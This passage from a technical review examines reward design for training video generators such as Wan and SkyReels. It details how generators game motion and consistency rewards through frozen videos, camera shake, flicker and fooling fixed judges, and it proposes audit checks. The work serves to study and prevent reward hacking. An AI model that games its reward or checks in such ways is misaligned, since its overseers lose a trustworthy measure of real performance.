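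SkyReels's dynamic degree rose from 64.63% to 72.36% after training with this reward. When Choi and colleagues trained SkyReels on the same mixture with two other algorithms, its dynamic degree fell to 47.56% with DiffusionNFT and 51.22% with RAM. A motion term that works with one training method may therefore fail with another.

Ban, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Stream4D*, use a smooth window for generators that build a video piece by piece. It has the bell-shaped formula in the table, with m₀ set to the median motion of the base model's videos. To keep the generator from reaching this speed by shaking, they multiply the window by two factors. One falls when neighboring points move in different directions. The other is approximately

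exp(−(average change in velocity)/m)

The factor equals 1 for steady movement. If an object reverses direction at full speed in every frame, the change in velocity is 2m and the factor drops to 0.14.

The main part of Ban and colleagues' reward reconstructs a scene that can contain moving objects, so a walking person doesn't automatically count as an error. Videos with less motion still scored slightly higher on it (the rank correlation between motion and score was −0.27), which is why the reward also includes the motion window. Because that window is centered on the base model's own median, it can't correct a base model whose videos have too little motion.

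### SHIFT: learning what real motion looks like

Generators can lose motion even when trained without a reward. *SHIFT* reports that ordinary fine-tuning on about 4,000 clips of real footage cut the dynamic degree of Stable Video Diffusion, an image-to-video generator, from 0.67 to 0.33. It addresses this with two rewards that compare a video's motion with the motion in real footage, without setting a target speed.

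The first reward, for motion between neighboring frames, starts from a quantity called the transport residual:

δ = ∂I/∂t + u · ∇I

I is the brightness at a point in the picture, ∂I/∂t is its rate of change over time, u is the optical flow, and ∇I is how brightness varies across the picture. When an edge moves to the right, the pixels it crosses change in brightness, but the flow accounts for the change, so δ is close to 0. When a texture flickers in place, the brightness changes without matching movement, so δ is large.

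Directly training a generator to make δ small produced blurry, static videos. This is another degenerate solution, since a still picture has no change in brightness and no flow, so δ is 0 everywhere. In real footage, lighting and sensor noise keep δ from being 0 everywhere. *SHIFT* therefore trains a network to tell δ maps of real videos from δ maps of generated ones, and the reward is higher the more real the network rates a map.

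The second reward covers longer movements. CoTracker3 tracks 1,024 points from random positions in the first frame, and another network uses their velocities, visibility and tracking confidence to classify the video as real or generated. Choosing new random points for each video makes it harder for the generator to exploit particular positions.

Training combines these rewards with ordinary fine-tuning on real clips. The two judging networks keep learning from the generator's latest videos, so a trick that fools them in one round may fail in the next. The results for Stable Video Diffusion were:

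| Version | Motion score | Appearance score | Fréchet Video Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 4.39 | 83.68 | 395.87 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 2.69 | 85.07 | 322.81 |
| SHIFT | 4.40 | 83.69 | 396.45 |

Fréchet Video Distance measures how much a set of generated videos differs from real ones, and lower is better. It depends mostly on how individual frames look, so it improved even as motion decreased.

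SHIFT preserved motion but lost the improvements from fine-tuning, and its results are almost identical to the base model's on all three measures. The same happened with Wan 2.2 5B, where ordinary fine-tuning reduced the distance from 284.68 to 151.44 but SHIFT left it at 282.24. Some of the lost improvement wasn't real, because the appearance score includes subject and background consistency, which rise when videos stand still. But these results still don't show that a generator trained with SHIFT can learn much from new footage while keeping its motion.

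Weaker versions of the method show how generators exploit such rewards. With only the first reward and none of the method's safeguards, VBench's combined motion measures rose from the base model's 85.89 to 91.01, but appearance fell to 81.62 and the distance rose to 502.60. A smaller judging network raised the motion measures to 94.72 and lowered appearance to 77.27, which *SHIFT* attributes to superficial texture artifacts. Adding the point-track reward raised dynamic degree from 68.54 to 75.93, apparently because flickering textures don't produce convincing long tracks.

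Fixed judges also stopped working as training continued. Between the seventh and ninth rounds, the reward kept climbing while the overall VBench score fell from 84.76 to 81.90. With judges that kept learning, the score stayed between 84.6 and 84.8.

### Wan-R1: a path that stillness can't complete

Some prompts have a goal that a program can check. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Wan-R1*, trained Wan 2.2 5B to solve mazes by generating a video. The generator receives a picture of a maze and has to show an agent, such as a colored ball, traveling from the start to the goal. A tracker follows the agent, and a program compares its path with the best one. The reward is

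0.3 × exact match + 0.5 × progress + 0.2 × fidelity

Exact match is 1 if every step is correct and 0 otherwise. Progress is the share of the path completed before the first mistake. Fidelity is the share of background pixels that stay close to their values in the first frame. Without the fidelity term, the generator could raise its reward by removing a wall that blocks the agent.

Suppose the best path has ten steps, and the agent takes six correctly before a wrong turn while 5% of the background changes. The reward is 0.49, with 0.30 from the correct steps and 0.19 from fidelity. A frozen video gets 0.20, all of it from fidelity, which is far below the 1.0 for a perfect solution but slightly above the 0.18 for a video in which the agent goes wrong immediately and 10% of the maze changes.

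Liu and colleagues started from a generator already trained on videos of solved mazes. Without this preparation, exact match stayed at 0% after training because, they explain, the generator almost never earned an informative reward. The fidelity term may make this worse. When no attempt gets the first step right, it is the only term that gives the videos different rewards, and it is highest when nothing moves.

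| Maze type | Exact match before | Exact match after | Fidelity before | Fidelity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 33.3% | 61.1% | 91.2% | 94.1% |
| Irregular | 56.9% | 47.9% | 98.1% | 98.1% |
| Traps | 38.9% | 90.3% | 93.3% | 94.9% |
| Three-dimensional | 65.3% | 94.4% | 95.7% | 95.6% |
| Sokoban | 4.2% | 30.6% | 94.1% | 73.0% |

Training helped on every type except the irregular mazes, which have curved paths. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, exact match rose sharply but fidelity fell by 21 points. Under the reward's weights, these changes still raise the average reward, because the higher exact match adds 0.079 and slightly better progress adds 0.013, while the lower fidelity subtracts only 0.042. Some of the lost fidelity may be harmless if the program counts a correctly pushed box as changed background. Liu and colleagues do not explain the drop.

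They argue that rewarding only perfect solutions gives the generator too little to learn from. Their figures for regular mazes don't support this well, because a reward based on exact match alone reached 58.3%, nearly as high as the version with progress. Using a vision-language model as the judge was far worse, at 11.1%. The judge gave high marks to videos in which the agent moved confidently along a wrong path.

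For a walking robot there is no list of correct steps, so Liu and colleagues compare the generated video with a recording of the robot making the trip. The reward is

0.5 × frame similarity + 0.2 × timing + 0.3 × endpoint similarity

Frame similarity compares the embeddings of corresponding frames, endpoint similarity does the same for only the first and last frames, and timing compares how the change in the embeddings builds up over the video. Because the reference recording contains motion, a frozen video no longer gets the best score. If the similarity between the recording and its own first frame falls steadily from 1 to 0.6, a frozen video gets about 0.8 for both similarity terms and 0.5 for timing, for a total of 0.74. A video of a robot walking the wrong way could score lower, so a frozen video remains a fairly safe choice. The trained generator nevertheless roughly halved the base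 model's errors in the robot's planned position on a benchmark of real navigation.

Rewarding the generator for following a required path is the most effective way to prevent static videos, but it needs a known solution or a reference recording. Most prompts have neither. For example, many different paths are correct for "a dog running across a field".

### How a sum of rewards fails

Suppose a reward adds a consistency score to a capped motion bonus. A generator makes three videos of the running dog:

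| Video | Consistency | Motion | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dog runs | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.70 |
| The dog is frozen and the camera shakes | 0.96 | 0.80 | 1.76 |
| Nothing moves | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.99 |

With the motion bonus, the still video scores lowest of the three, but the shaking camera scores higher than the run. Multiplying the scores instead of adding them, as with WorldArena's gate, would give 0.72 for the run and 0.77 for the shaking camera. Neither rule helps when the generator can easily satisfy the motion term. Shaking is also likely to appear in the samples more often than a good run.

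In *Rethinking Reward Signals in Video GRPO*, Li, Liang and colleagues trained Wan 2.1 1.3B using a plain sum of three learned scores as the reward. The motion quality and prompt match scores rose, while the visual quality score fell from 3.448 to 3.412. The total reward still rose because the gains outweighed the loss.

Their remedy, TaRoS, changes the weights during training. A component gets more weight when its average passes a threshold and when it clearly separates the videos in a group, and less when all the videos score about the same. All three scores then rose, with visual quality at 3.501. When 65 people compared TaRoS with the untrained generator, they preferred TaRoS's motion 48% of the time and the untrained generator's 19%, and otherwise saw no clear difference. That comparison doesn't show how much the changing weights contributed, because it didn't include a generator trained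 with the plain sum. Li, Liang and colleagues say that TaRoS reduces reward hacking without eliminating it.

It also seems to have no effect on how many videos move. Choi and colleagues report a dynamic degree of 58.33% for the plain sum and 57.67% for TaRoS with the same three scores. Reweighting changes how much a component contributes to the reward but not what it measures, so a motion score that counts camera shake as motion will do so at any weight.

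A still video can also score highest when the motion reward is only one term in a sum. In Choi and colleagues' mixture, the dynamic-tracking reward has a weight of 0.7, so a still video loses at most 0.7 and still outscores a moving one if the other terms favor it by more than it loses. This may explain why, in *GraftOOD* (Fu, He and colleagues, 2026), adding a RAFT-based motion reward to a model of human preference slowed the decline in dynamic degree but didn't stop it.

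With the preference reward alone, the algorithms that raised the preference score the most also reduced motion the most. Three of them raised the score from 4.70 to 5.11, 7.23 and 8.10, while dynamic degree fell from 48.61% to 28.67%, 14.24% and 4.86%, respectively. Fu and colleagues then gave the most effective algorithm four example videos, some from stronger generators, for about one prompt in six. Dynamic degree recovered to 44.41%, but the preference score dropped to 7.32. They caution that a higher dynamic degree doesn't prove coherent motion.

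### Auditing a trained generator

No single score can rule out these failures, but six checks cover most of them:

| Check | A failure it catches | A failure it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Compare with the base model on the same prompts | Motion lost during training | Stillness that the base model already had |
| Plot consistency against motion | A higher average that comes only from slower videos | Flicker that the program counts as motion |
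| Measure camera and subject motion separately | A camera gliding past a frozen subject | A subject that moves but does the wrong thing |
| Use a tracker and embedding that were not in the reward | Exploitation of one model's mistakes | A bias towards stillness that both models share |
| Include prompts that ask for stillness | Movement added where it doesn't belong | Slower movement in action scenes |
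| Have people watch samples | Events that make no sense but score well | A slight slowdown in every video |

The trained generator and the base model should start from the same random noise when they are compared. The choice of settings can determine whether motion appears to have risen or fallen. Choi and colleagues trained SkyReels at a higher resolution and reported that its dynamic degree improved from 38.62% to 49.19%. The lower figure is for the base model with classifier-free guidance, a common technique that strengthens the influence of the prompt. The trained version doesn't use this technique, and without it the base model reached 54.10%. An audit should report both comparisons and cover several stages of training, since SHIFT's version with fixed judges looked fine two rounds before it collapsed.

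In the plot, each video is one point, with its speed in pixels per frame on the horizontal axis and its consistency on the vertical axis. After a real improvement, the trained generator's points lie above the base model's at the same speed, rather than just moving along the same curve towards slower speeds. If the trained generator makes hardly any fast videos, the two models can't be compared at high speed, but the lack of fast videos already shows that training reduced motion.

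One can separate the subject's motion from the camera's by outlining the subject with a mask tracker, estimating the camera's path from the background, and subtracting the movement that the camera alone would cause. This calculation depends on the subject's distance from the camera, as the example of the nearby dog shows. The check would have revealed the nearly frozen subjects that dynamic degree did not detect in the WorldAlign experiments.

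Ban and colleagues, for example, scored their three generators with both the model from the reward and a second model that had a different design and different training data. The scores measured how well a reconstruction of the scene reproduced the generated frames. The gains were 3.46, 5.53 and 6.76 decibels with the first model and 0.96, 2.18 and 4.58 with the second. The improvement is therefore not limited to the model in the reward, though some of it may be. The two models' scales aren't strictly comparable.

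Testing on prompts that ask for stillness matters most when the reward contains a motion term, because the motion terms described above apply to every prompt. A video generated from "A dog asleep in a field" gets almost no dynamic-tracking reward unless something in it moves. Testing a few dozen such prompts, some also asking for a fixed camera, would show whether the trained generator makes the dog twitch or the camera drift more than the base model does. This is worth checking because the flickering score dropped after Choi and colleagues' training.

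People should watch whole videos in random order without knowing which generator made them. They should judge first whether the requested action happens, and only then whether the dog keeps its appearance. Otherwise, they may prefer a clean still video, as viewers did in the training data for DenseDPO. The sample should include the videos with the highest rewards, where exploits are most likely, and others chosen at random.

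An automatic judge is a poor replacement for human raters unless it has been tested on videos with suppressed motion. Li, Gao and colleagues tested judges on videos with held frames and other manipulations of the motion. A learned score for motion quality agreed with the human majority in only 23% of comparisons, compared with 87% for a model they had trained to be sensitive to motion. The judge's instructions also matter. Ban and colleagues instructed a language model that a video could win on consistency only if it kept its motion. When they retrained the generator LongLive with VideoGPA's method, LongLive's reconstruction score rose by about three decibels, but this judge preferred the retrained model's video to the base model's for only 33% of prompts.
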